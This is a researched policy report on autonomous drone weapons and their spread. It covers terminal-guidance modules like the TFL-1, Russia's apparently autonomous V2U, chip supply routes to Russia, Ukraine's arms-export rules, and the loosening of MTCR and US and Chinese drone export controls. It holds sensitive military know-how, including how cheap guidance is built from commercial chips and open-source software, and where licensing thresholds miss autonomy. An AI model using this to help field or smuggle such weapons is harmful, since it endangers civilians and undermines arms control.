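The main worry is that the weapon will attack the wrong thing. Kallenborn contrasted the Harpy, which responds to radar signals, with camera-based software that might mistake a child for a soldier. He called such software brittle, citing research in which changing a single pixel changed what a program recognised. The risk depends heavily on the target. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an article by Nasu for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, notes that fighters in a civil war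 often wear civilian clothes and that a farmer may carry a rifle to defend his land. Software trained to recognise uniforms would miss those fighters, and training it to recognise weapons instead would lead it to attack the farmer.

Nasu also raises the problem of wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. A camera might detect a soldier dropping his rifle, but it is harder to detect that a man is unconscious or too badly hurt to let go of his weapon. This matters for Libya, where the panel described attacks on retreating soldiers.

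Errors can also do military harm. A munition that dives on a burnt-out tank is wasted, and one that crosses a border or hits a neutral ship could start or widen a war. Commanders are wary of weapons whose effects they cannot predict. For example, the South Korean company DoDAAM originally built its Super aEgis II, an automated gun turret sold to customers in the Middle East, to fire without human approval. Its engineers said in 2015 that all their customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. In response, the company required an operator to enter a password before the gun could fire.

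Legal responsibility is the other restraint, though its strength varies. Nasu argues that commanders are accountable for any weapon they use, including autonomous ones. Knowingly using one that cannot spare people who surrender may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is a war crime. He thinks commanders can meet their obligations by using such weapons only in areas without civilians. That works better on a front line between armies than in the counter-insurgency wars that many buyers of cheap drones are fighting.

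It also assumes a commander who expects to be held to account. UNIDIR expected the first users of these weapons to be forces that would accept poor performance and were indifferent to the harm it caused, rather than the rich states that lead in the technology. The National Interest makes a similar point about authoritarian governments fighting domestic opponents, which may even welcome some unreliability. DoDAAM's customers in the Middle East were buying a gun that guards a fixed site, where waiting for a person causes few problems. These observations can both be right, in which case the buyers who would use autonomous weapons most carefully will hold back longest.

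### The position in late 2026

Terminal guidance is now common in exported munitions. Munitions that autonomously select radars as targets have been for sale since the 1990s. Autonomous selection of vehicles and people has been publicly tested, and there are reports of its use in some conflicts. The best-supported reports come from Ukraine, where Russia's V2U munition is said to identify targets without an operator. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* describes states as moving towards more autonomous armed drones with integrated AI, though this concerns the direction of development more than what armies already have.

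In November 2026, during UN talks in Geneva, activists campaigning for a ban told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in select instances but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners have no reason to play the danger down, so their assessment is some evidence that publicly known use went no further. Actual use may be higher, because a weapon that chooses its own targets leaves no visible trace of having done so, and armies that use one have little reason to announce it. No public evidence shows that a state has bought a camera-guided weapon abroad and let it choose its own targets in combat.

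## 2022–2026: The war in Ukraine makes autonomous guidance cheap and adds new sellers

By 2026 Ukrainian units could buy terminal guidance as a separate part for about $50 and fit it to a drone that cost a few hundred dollars. Russia was putting similar guidance into drones made of foam and plywood. Before the war, terminal guidance usually came built into much more expensive munitions. Ukraine had effectively banned arms exports since the 2022 invasion, but it began opening its arms industry to foreign buyers.

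### Why drones needed to finish attacks alone

Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). More than 1.5 million were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot flies by video. Vision of Humanity puts production in 2025 at nearly 5 million. KSE Institute (2025), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, put capacity at 10 million a year, so factories could make far more than the government was buying. Long-range drones are a small part of these totals. Ukraine made about 300 a day in August 2026, or roughly 110,000 a year, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

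Front-line operators told CSIS that only 10–15% of FPV flights succeed, and that even very skilled pilots reach just 30–50%. Jamming is a major cause of failure. Soldiers protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that reach 200–300 metres, so a drone tends to lose contact with its pilot just before it reaches its target. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, hills block the signal, and video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit. Terminal guidance helps with all of these problems because the software takes over while the pilot can still see the target.

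Fibre-optic cable is a strong competitor to autonomous guidance because it gives the enemy no signal to jam. Cable-guided drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026, *20% to 70%*). The cable's weight leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries (Bondar 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, reported that countermeasures to cable drones were in development. So far, though, jamming has created at least as much demand for cable as for guidance software.

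### From whole weapons to add-on modules

Ukrainian companies found that they could sell guidance without selling a drone. CSIS describes modules smaller than a bar of soap, containing a commercial chip loaded with the software and sometimes a camera. Developers retrain open-source image-recognition software on footage from the war. Many modules provide only terminal guidance, but one company, ZIR System, sells a module that also detects infantry and vehicles on its own. The company is working towards a drone that flies, searches and attacks independently.

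The best-documented module is the TFL-1, made by The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company founded in 2023. The company has investors from the EU, the United States and Canada, and says it designed the module for production in the hundreds of thousands a month (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*). The module fits dozens of drone models, and units can buy it on the state-run Brave1 marketplace, according to Resilience Media. Manufacturers also build it into new drones, including a certified model sold by one of Ukraine's biggest FPV makers, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site.

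For each confirmed strike with a TFL-1 module, the army gives soldiers extra points to spend on equipment, according to The Fourth Law in Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). One point is worth about $242, several times the price of the module. A more elaborate version, priced in razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, has a thermal camera for night attacks.

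| Date | Product | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TFL-1 module | $50–100 | CSIS |
| September 2025 | FPV drone with TFL-1 built in | 18,500 hryvnias (about $450) | Ukrainska Pravda |
| October 2025 | The Fourth Law's modules | About $70 | DroneXL |
| 2026 | TFL-1 module on Brave1 | About $50 | Resilience Media |
| 2026 | Night FPV drone with TFL-1 | 48,000 hryvnias (about $1,100) | razomua.media |

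The module's price seems to have gradually fallen, but the trend is uncertain because the quotes come from different dates and are probably for different quantities. The table uses the exchange rate that Ukrainska Pravda applies to the reward points, which does not match its conversion of 18,500 hryvnias to $382. On these figures, guidance makes up between a tenth and a quarter of the price of a basic FPV drone.

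The number of drones that carry such modules is harder to establish. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's production. NORDA Dynamics, a competitor of The Fourth Law, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 modules, a figure that presumably comes from the company. Even that would equip only about 1% of the drones Ukraine made in 2025. DroneXL wrote that guidance was already standard across the FPV fleet by October 2025, which would require far larger deliveries than anyone has documented.

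Russia took a similar path with the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone that volunteers developed in garages before the state paid for mass production. Its basic version reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition with similar capabilities. Bondar reports that every version now in mass production has terminal guidance. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not recognise what it is. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and about 400 Lancets.

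### How much guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch of flight, raises the share of drone strikes that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold gain, although the two ranges are consistent with a gain of 3.5 to 8 times. CSIS also says that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, but this is roughly what the two success rates imply, so it isn't separate evidence.

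The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and companies, some of whom sell the modules, and not from launch records. The gain from guidance also depends on the skill of the pilot it is compared with. It would perhaps double the success rate of a very skilled pilot, who succeeds 30–50% of the time without it. Pilots may also switch the guidance on only after a drone has survived most of its flight, and a count that left out the earlier losses would overstate how well the software works.

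The makers' own evidence is weaker. razomua.media repeats a claim that guidance adds 10% to the cost of a drone and makes its strikes two to four times as effective. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that all of the first ten test launches of the TFL-1 hit their targets, with the module guiding the last 400–500 metres. A module with a true hit rate of 75% would still hit ten times in a row in about one of every 18 such series, and test launches are a poor guide to how it handles smoke, decoys or camouflage. A hit also may not destroy the target, because the software can steer a drone into a tank without finding its weakest point.

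Guidance probably raises the hit rate substantially, though nobody has published data good enough to say by how much. Its effect on training may matter as much to foreign buyers. An instructor told CSIS that soldiers learn the guided functions in hours or even minutes. FPV flying normally takes long practice, so guidance reduces the training buyers need before they can use these drones.

### Saker Scout and the V2U

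Two drones in the war may go beyond terminal guidance. One is Ukraine's Saker Scout, which can recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing satellite positioning or its radio link, according to Vision of Humanity. Recognition software and terminal guidance together would explain both abilities, so they do not show that the drone chooses its own targets.

Other accounts suggest that Ukrainian drones do not routinely select their own targets. CSIS found in 2025 that people still made the decisions to attack. In March 2026, KSE Institute (2026) still described military AI in Ukraine as mainly human-in-the-loop. DroneXL reports that Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets for long-range drones, which spend hours over civilian areas.

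The evidence is stronger for Russia's V2U, a small fixed-wing drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a range of 40–60 km. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used. Those from October and November had no modem or other link, so nobody could have steered them or called off an attack. They carried an Nvidia computer and reportedly ran a publicly available image-recognition network that the Russians trained to find vehicles, infrastructure and people.

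A missing radio does not by itself show that a drone selects its own targets, as the Shahed-136 demonstrates. The case that the V2U does so rests on the combination of a missing radio, recognition software and reported behaviour in flight. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. This is the most alarming report about the drone, but it predates the versions without modems, so an operator might have been involved.

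Bondar also describes V2Us flying in groups of six or seven, and infers that they recognise each other by markings painted on their wings. Almost all the physical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising Russian abuses but also has the wreckage. The V2U is probably an autonomous weapon by both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions. Its software relies on contrast, shape and movement, which are a poor basis for telling a military truck from a civilian one.

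### Western chips in Russian drones

The V2U's Nvidia computer sat on a Chinese circuit board, which is typical of how such chips reach Russian drones. Bondar searched Ukrainian military intelligence's public database of parts from Russian weapons and identified 705 drone parts that could support AI functions: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total.

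These percentages reflect who designed or branded the parts, not who sold them to Russia. Direct exports from Western countries fell sharply after the 2022 sanctions, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. India became the second-largest source of restricted technology after China, according to 2024 reporting that Bondar cites. Indian firms could export it legally because India had not joined the sanctions. One route ran through drug makers that shipped servers containing Nvidia chips worth $300 million. These servers can train software but are not carried on drones.

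The database counts parts that Ukraine recovered and catalogued, not the number Russia bought, and it includes any processor that could in theory run AI software. Still, Ukrainian intelligence keeps finding such parts in new designs. It identified 93 foreign-made electronic components in the jet-powered Geran-5, according to *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. Rushton (2026), in *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*, reported that China began requiring export licences in November 2026 for some drone parts, including engines that Russia uses in its jet drones.

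Software moves between civilian and military use as easily as chips do. A Lancet operator told Russian television that he could switch on a feature called "Ira" to handle the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, a product the Lancet's maker sells for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires. Ukrainian specialists doubted that one widely publicised Lancet strike was autonomous, because the drone's path looked manually controlled.

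### Ukraine opens its exports

President Zelensky announced a new export policy on 28 April 2026, saying that the army would take what it needed and manufacturers could sell the rest. Some parts of the industry had up to 50% spare capacity. Livingstone (2026), in *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs*, reports that by mid-May Ukraine had signed four export contracts and was pursuing about 20 more in the Middle East and elsewhere. Adamowski (2026), in *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up*, expected Gulf states threatened by Iran to be among the first large-scale buyers of Ukrainian air-defence technology.

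A company must apply for permission to sell. The defence and foreign ministries, two intelligence agencies and the security service examine the application, and a commission under the National Security and Defence Council makes the final decision (LB.ua, *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек*, 2026). The commission restarted in February after a long break, stopped again for more than a month in the summer, and got a new chairman in September. On 1 July the government created a faster procedure that bypasses the commission if every agency agrees and the product is not on a list of critical weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said states with an intergovernmental "Drone Deal" agreement would be able to buy directly from Ukrainian manufacturers.

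Three months later the fast procedure had not produced a single permit. Laichter (2026) found in *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper* that the government had not finished the lists of critical weapons and eligible countries, so companies did not know what they could sell or to whom. Manufacturers also objected to charges of 20% on finished products and 30% on components. A 2023 rule caps their profit on drones sold to the Ukrainian state at 25% of production costs. A drone that costs $100 to make could therefore sell for $125, and if it were exported at that price, the 20% charge would take the whole $25 profit.

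The charge is hardest on component makers. An industry representative gave the example of a Chinese sensor that sells for $150 and a Ukrainian equivalent that costs $120 to make. If the Ukrainian company matches the Chinese price, it keeps $105, which is $15 less than the sensor costs to make. Makers of guidance modules face the same problem if officials class the modules as components. Makers of finished drones can absorb the charge more easily because foreign armies pay more than Ukrainian units do. In June 2026 a Ukrainian unit agreed to pay about $513 each for FPV drones, while the Pentagon's price for drones with similar key specifications was $4,500.

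The main fear in Ukraine about exports had been that companies would sell abroad at higher prices instead of supplying Ukrainian soldiers. Livingstone thought in May that this fear had eased, partly because foreign funding for Ukraine's defence industry rose from about $600 million in 2024 to $6.1 billion in 2025. But the government has not finished its list of critical weapons, which suggests that the fear remains.

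Some sales are going ahead anyway. In October 2026 the US military ordered another 1,320 FPV drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones (Safronov, 2026, *U.S. Orders Additional 1,320 Ukrainian F10 FPV Drones*). That same month, the Pentagon slowed its drone contest because Ukrainian entrants were waiting for export permits and visas (Greenberg, 2026, *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow*). Ukraine therefore still exports far fewer drones than its production would allow, and its first customers are mostly allies or wealthy states.

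### Production and software abroad

Ukrainian companies can also avoid some of these obstacles by building drones in other countries. In December 2025 Frontline Robotics of Ukraine and Quantum Systems of Germany started a joint venture, the first to make Ukrainian drones elsewhere in Europe. By spring it had delivered a batch to Ukraine's forces, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. At that stage the German factory was adding to Ukraine's supply rather than selling to other countries, but drones made there for other customers would presumably need German licences. A draft memorandum between Ukraine and the US State Department would bring Ukrainian technology into joint ventures with American companies. Ukraine has also offered its AI targeting technology to Britain, Litnarovych (2026) reports.

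American and European companies have also developed guidance software, but they still deliver much of it inside their own aircraft. Quantum Systems has sent more than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones to Ukraine. It is also developing a target-recognition package, Receptor AI, and plans to use Ukrainian data for it. The American company Shield AI demonstrated its Hivemind software on its V-BAT drone in Ukraine in 2024. The drone navigated without satellite signals and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets then struck. Scaleout and Israel's Axon Vision supply software for other companies' aircraft and munitions.

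### Four routes to a buyer

An army can now get autonomous functions in at least four ways, and governments have much more control over some of these ways than over others.

| Route | Example | Who can refuse | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weapon | Kargu-2 | The seller's government; sometimes the government of a country that makes an essential part | The weapon, but not whether software chose the target |
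| Module | TFL-1 | The maker, and its government if the module needs a licence | Very little until someone examines a wreck |
| Licensed factory | Russia's Shahed plant | The original seller, until the buyer has learned to make the weapon; then the host government | Buildings and often the contract; output is harder to judge |
| Software update | New recognition software for drones already delivered | The company, and its government if the law covers intangible transfers | Almost nothing |

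A finished weapon is the easiest of the four to stop, or at least to notice. A licensed factory is easy to see, but refusal works only at an early stage, as with Russia's Shahed plant. Bondar cites reports that Iran has since used Russian-made Shaheds against the United Arab Emirates.

Guidance modules are harder to track than whole drones, because a few boxes could hold enough for a thousand aircraft. A buyer can also fit them to aircraft bought elsewhere, so the state that licensed the aircraft may never learn that their capabilities have changed. Suppliers keep some technical control. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, which makes it much harder to copy than the hardware, and that one widely used guidance system needs a PIN before each mission. These measures help protect the technology if an enemy captures a drone, but they do not restrain a customer who has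 the PIN.

Software updates are the least visible route, but they may give the supplier the most lasting influence. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* says that the TFL-1 can receive updates over the air, so its maker could add target selection after a government had licensed it only for terminal guidance. Recognition software also goes out of date as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so a buyer's drones gradually perform worse if it loses access to updates.

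A state with competent engineers can avoid all four routes by combining commercial chips with open-source software, as Russia did with the V2U. But it cannot download a large collection of labelled images of the vehicles it expects to fight. CSIS advises countries without battlefield data to start building such a collection well in advance. Ukraine has one and lets vetted companies train software on it inside a protected system, without handing over the images. Ukraine can refuse access to the collection whether or not its export law covers the finished software.

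## 1987–2026: What export controls stopped and why they were loosened

In the 1980s, American officials designed the main international rule on drone exports to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The rule limited sales of the largest armed drones, but most buyers were content with smaller ones. Sellers outside the rule also took many of the customers that the United States refused. The United States cited competition from these sellers when it loosened its controls in 2020, 2025 and 2026. The thresholds in these rules do not depend on whether a weapon chooses its own targets.

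### A regime for missiles

In the 1970s American officials debated whether to treat missiles like other conventional arms or like the nuclear warheads they might carry. Tom Karako of CSIS recounts the debate in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay that argues for clearing away outdated arms agreements. During talks with the Soviet Union in 1978–79, the US arms control agency suggested putting ballistic missiles on a list of "weapons of ill repute", but the two sides reached no agreement. President Reagan settled the question in 1982 by ordering officials to hinder foreign programmes for nuclear-capable missiles. Negotiations with six allies then produced the MTCR in 1987.

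The 500 kg and 300 km thresholds were both meant to cover missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. A Pentagon working group proposed them in June 1983. It based the weight on an estimate by a specialist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450–1,000 kg. It based the distance on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. The group also suggested an accuracy limit of about 10 km, since a 20-kiloton weapon that missed a city by more than that would do much less damage. A Reaper came under the strong presumption of denial because it can carry the weight of a crude atomic bomb across a small war zone.

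The partners also adopted a "no undercut" policy. When one refuses to export an item, the others refuse too, so that none profits from another's restraint. But the policy doesn't bind China, Israel or Iran. It also covers only the item refused, so it did not stop Turkey, a partner, from selling TB2s to states that could not get Reapers.

The regime had more success against missiles. Although Karako wants to overhaul it, he credits it with slowing or reversing Scud-type missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. Western companies dominated the technology at the time, and a small group of governments could concentrate on a few suspect programmes. Neither was true of armed drones after 2010.

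### The 2016 declaration on armed drones

By 2016 China had delivered armed drones to several states that could not get them from Washington, and the Obama administration tried to persuade other governments to accept common standards. On 5 October that year the State Department published a joint declaration with 44 countries on the responsible export and use of armed drones. The number of countries had reached 48 by late October, according to Jensen's *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, and 53 by the following year, according to a joint statement by campaign groups that Amnesty International published. The signatories endorsed five principles, including awareness of the laws of war and human rights law when using armed drones.

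China, Israel, Russia and France did not sign the U.S. declaration on armed drone exports, VOA reported. Neither did India, according to Defense News' *White House rolls out armed drone declaration*, or Turkey, according to the defence news site Quwa's *U.S. introduces declaration for guiding armed drone exports*. China or Turkey has since become the first supplier of armed drones to 39 of the 48 states that imported them.

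Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the declaration. Lawfare, a national security law website, doubted that it would do much to slow the spread of armed drones and warned that it could hinder American exports. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center told Defense News that its standards were lower than those in American law, so American companies would still face stricter rules than their competitors. The campaign groups wanted firm commitments instead of principles, and a process for reviewing whether states kept them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has studied the spread of armed drones, was more positive because he thought the United States could use the declaration to influence states that wanted to buy American drones. That influence was limited by then, because such states could also buy Chinese ones.

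### Washington loosens its rules on large drones

The United States first tried to change the MTCR with its partners' agreement. It presented a paper at their 2017 meeting, and in March 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain speed from Category I to Category II. Fast delivery vehicles are generally more effective, so a speed limit could separate surveillance drones from cruise missiles. An American official said in July 2020 that the United States had repeatedly revised the proposal to meet partners' objections, according to the Congressional Research Service.

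On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would apply the change on its own. It would treat selected drones that cannot exceed 800 km/h, such as the Reaper, as Category II items, which do not face the strong presumption of denial. Clarke Cooper, an assistant secretary of state, justified the change by citing "the growing proliferation of [the] technology, particularly by China". The White House said the old standards gave "an unfair advantage to countries outside of the MTCR" and hurt American industry. Kimball notes that American arms makers had lobbied for the change for years.

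The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, it gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners. This change covered missiles as well as drones, unlike the one in 2020, but it kept the presumption of denial and excluded factories. Later in 2025, Karako could not tell whether anyone had used the new discretion.

In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further by having the State Department review drone requests much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft, case by case under its general arms export policy. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading supplier of drones instead of "ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). In 2020 officials had complained mainly about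 China, but by 2025 they also had to compete with Turkey, a NATO ally and fellow member of the MTCR.

Saudi Arabia was waiting for the decision. In spring 2025 it had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s, which could become part of a $142 billion arms deal. Stone and Catchpole (2025) reported for Reuters, in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, that the change would also help the UAE and eastern European states that had struggled to buy the best American drones.

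Saudi Arabia's purchases show how restraint by one seller can lead to looser rules. The kingdom bought Chinese drones from 2014 and Turkish Akıncıs in 2023, while the United States would not sell it Reapers. American officials then cited Chinese and Turkish sales as a reason to relax the rule that had kept the United States out of that market. Lobbying may also have contributed, and governments tend to present commercial decisions as security policy. But the lost-sales argument would have been far less persuasive if nobody else had been selling armed drones.

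### Commercial drones and the three-hour line

The State Department licenses military drones, while the Commerce Department licenses most civilian ones. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security used to control most commercial drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight for at least 30 minutes. That covered many drones used for filming, farming and inspection.

The Bureau of Industry and Security began to relax these rules after President Trump ordered it in June 2025 to speed up exports of American-made civilian drones. From January 2026, exporters could send drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence. Some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers could go to close allies under simpler conditions, as long as they could not carry 500 kg over 300 km. *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) gives "broad foreign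 availability" as the reason for the first change. The bureau expected about 30 fewer licence applications a year, so the January rule affected a small trade.

The August rule was much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours and dropped the test of whether a drone could withstand gusts of wind. It also lifted those controls on software and technology for drones below the new threshold. According to the law firm Steptoe, exporters can now send most of these products to most destinations without a licence. Exports for military use or to military users still face controls, as do drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. Drones with a range of 300 km or more stay under separate missile controls.

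On the same day, President Trump imposed tariffs on imported drones to support American manufacturers, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). Drones above 25 kg and those with thermal cameras face a 100% duty, and most smaller drones face 25%, with lower rates for several allies. The government was thus trying to help the same companies at home and abroad, although the tariffs also raise the cost of some foreign parts that American manufacturers use.

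China also changed its rules that year, partly in the opposite direction. On 5 August it ended simplified licensing for controlled drones, components and technology going to the United States and ordered a strict review of each export, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026). On 19 October it announced a more general rule, in force from 18 November. Exporters need a licence for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more, Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, an article in the state-run Global Times. For some drones that fly for less than three hours, exporters can instead file information before each shipment and receive a certificate.

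| Longest flight | United States, from August 2026 | China, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | No licence for most destinations | Outside the endurance rule |
| 30 minutes to 3 hours | No licence for most destinations | Certificate for each shipment, if the drone can fly in gusts of 46.3 km/h |
| 3 hours or more | Licence for most destinations | Licence |

The table leaves out controls on military users, sensors, sprayers and long-range drones. Both governments settled on three hours within about ten weeks, though there is no public evidence that one copied the other. The Chinese ministry attributed its update to technical developments that the industry had reported.

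AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026) stressed the October rule's restrictions, which Chinese officials said would prevent "illicit" use in conflicts, while Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) described the rule as an adjustment. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the rule tightens control over some products and eases paperwork for others. DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026) reports that the rule also covers some engines and components, along with software and technology that meet set thresholds.

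China can restrict exports of commercial drones more easily than the United States can restrict exports of armed ones. A single Chinese company, DJI, has more than two thirds of the world drone market, so a customer refused a Chinese product has few equally cheap alternatives. The United States had much less power over buyers of large armed drones once China and Turkey were selling them. Competition puts pressure on controls mainly where another supplier is ready to fill the order. China's August rule shows that a dominant seller can also use controls against a rival.

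### What the controls achieved

The MTCR had its clearest effect on sales of the largest drones. The Congressional Research Service lists only France, Italy, Germany and Britain as buyers of American Category I drones, but Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain also have them. All seven are MTCR partners. Countries outside the MTCR also paid some attention to the Category I threshold, a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. China built its Wing Loong II to carry 480 kg, and Karako describes the limits as having become a kind of international norm. But a TB2 needs to carry only a fraction of 500 kg to attack vehicles and people.

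American refusals to sell drones delayed some buyers by months or a couple of years, and Canada's ban on camera exports left Turkey with a worse replacement for a time. The United States also set conditions on how buyers could use its drones, but governments that expected trouble with those conditions could buy elsewhere. The conditions therefore probably had the least effect on the governments most likely to break them.

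The controls did not stop most first-time buyers, who bought Category II drones such as the TB2, and sanctions on Iran did not stop the Shahed-136. Baykar offered Indonesia and Saudi Arabia local production of the Akıncı, although its advertised payload puts it in Category I and the guidelines ban the export of Category I production facilities. Local assembly may not count as a production facility under the guidelines, and Turkey can interpret them for itself, as the United States has done.

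### The case for reform and the reply

Karako thinks the American changes are too timid. He argues that missiles and drones are now so common that owning them is little evidence of a state's nuclear ambitions, and that precise guidance makes them useful without a large warhead. He also argues that American refusals to sell left demand intact, helped create new industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel, and opened the market to China, which sells drones without American-style limits on their use. He wants a presumption of approval for close allies, while keeping the control list, the no-undercut policy and strict controls on rivals.

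Karako also argues that allies need long-range weapons to deter Russia and China, and fears that those who cannot get them will consider nuclear weapons instead. He points out that Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister, raised the idea of sharing American nuclear weapons soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), Kari Bingen, who directs the think tank's Aerospace Security Project, added that foreign sales give American companies money for research and customers other than the US government.

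Karako's evidence on drones is weaker than his general argument. Israel was using drones in combat in 1982, five years before the MTCR existed, so the regime cannot have created its drone industry. Turkey also began developing drones before the United States refused to sell it armed ones. Karako says that Ukraine had Turkish drones and no American ones in February 2022 because of MTCR restrictions. But relaxing the regime did not remove the American fear that Russia would capture the technology, which Kuramitsu says was still keeping the United States from supplying Ukraine with large drones in September 2025.

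Supporters of arms control worry most about the example that the United States sets. In 2020 Stohl said that the first reinterpretation "allows others to ignore international restraints". Bob Menendez, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned that it would send deadly weapons to human rights abusers. Karako answers that American fighter aircraft already come with conditions on human rights and security, and that drones would too. That is true of American sales, but it does not help if Turkey or China cites the reinterpretation to justify sales without such conditions. The 2020 change made it harder for Washington to object when Pakistan and Saudi Arabia later bought Turkey's Akıncı, although Turkey might well have sold the aircraft anyway.

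In a 2018 speech, former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned that relaxing Category I controls on drones could make it easier to argue for also relaxing them on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Karako's 2025 essay makes that argument. Whether this is a problem depends on how far one trusts the governments that would receive the missiles.

The two sides also disagree about whether looser rules win customers. Stohl predicted that the 2020 change would not open markets that China and Israel already dominated, since demand was moving to smaller drones that Category I never covered. Later sales largely support her. Turkey supplied 21 of the 28 states that became owners after May 2022, and in November 2026 the UAE was still pressing for the American drones it had wanted for years. Karako would say this shows how slowly the State Department applied the reforms. Canada,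 Denmark and India have ordered American aircraft for delivery in 2028 or 2029, so it is too early to judge the effect of the 2025 change.

Reformers' best argument is that the MTCR was created to limit the spread of nuclear delivery systems, which may be a poor reason to refuse to sell a Reaper. The Congressional Research Service notes that RAND Corporation studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that states would convert such drones to deliver weapons of mass destruction. But the regime was also one of the few international restraints on selling armed drones, and the United States loosened it without putting a comparable agreement in its place.

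### Thresholds and autonomy

Licensing officials can check range, payload and endurance from a data sheet or a test flight. They have no comparable way to measure software that selects targets, which a small drone can carry as easily as a large one. Sorting some of the weapons in this report by MTCR category shows that the thresholds are a poor guide to autonomy.

| Weapon | Range and load | MTCR category | Chooses its own targets? |
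|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Over 300 km; more than 500 kg | I | No |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Over 300 km; up to 150 kg | II | No |
| Shahed-136, basic version | About 2,000 km; far below 500 kg | II | No |
| Kargu-2 | 10 km; under 8 kg in total | Neither | Shown in a public test |
| V2U | 40–60 km; warhead up to 3 kg | Neither | Probably |

The best evidence of target selection is for the smallest weapons in the table, partly because they fly near the front, where jamming is heaviest. Exporters of weapons like the Kargu-2 generally still need an arms licence, because controls on military goods also cover small weapons. A licensing office could refuse a licence because of a weapon's software, but none of the changes since 2016 makes target selection a reason for refusal.

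Endurance is no better a test, yet the August 2026 rule ties American software controls to it. Software for a drone that flies for two hours lost its national security controls, while software for a four-hour drone kept them, even if both recognise the same vehicles. The bureau kept controls on sales for military use, and a drone with even one feature added for a military customer may still fall under stricter military rules. Both safeguards depend on someone knowing that the sale or feature is for military use. Software that follows objects for a pipeline inspector needs no military feature, and the maker of Russia's Lancet sells such a product.

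Controls on components come closer to restricting what autonomy requires. The American rule still covers certain thermal cameras, which help software find targets at night. The bureau kept that control to prevent adversaries from buying cheap drones and removing their sensors. But an ordinary camera and a commercial chip are enough for many daytime attacks. China's October rule covers autopilots designed for drones and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. Of the provisions in these rules, the one on radio equipment comes closest to limiting swarms. But it applies only to equipment designed for drones that the rule already controls, and drones that coordinate among themselves need a ground station less.

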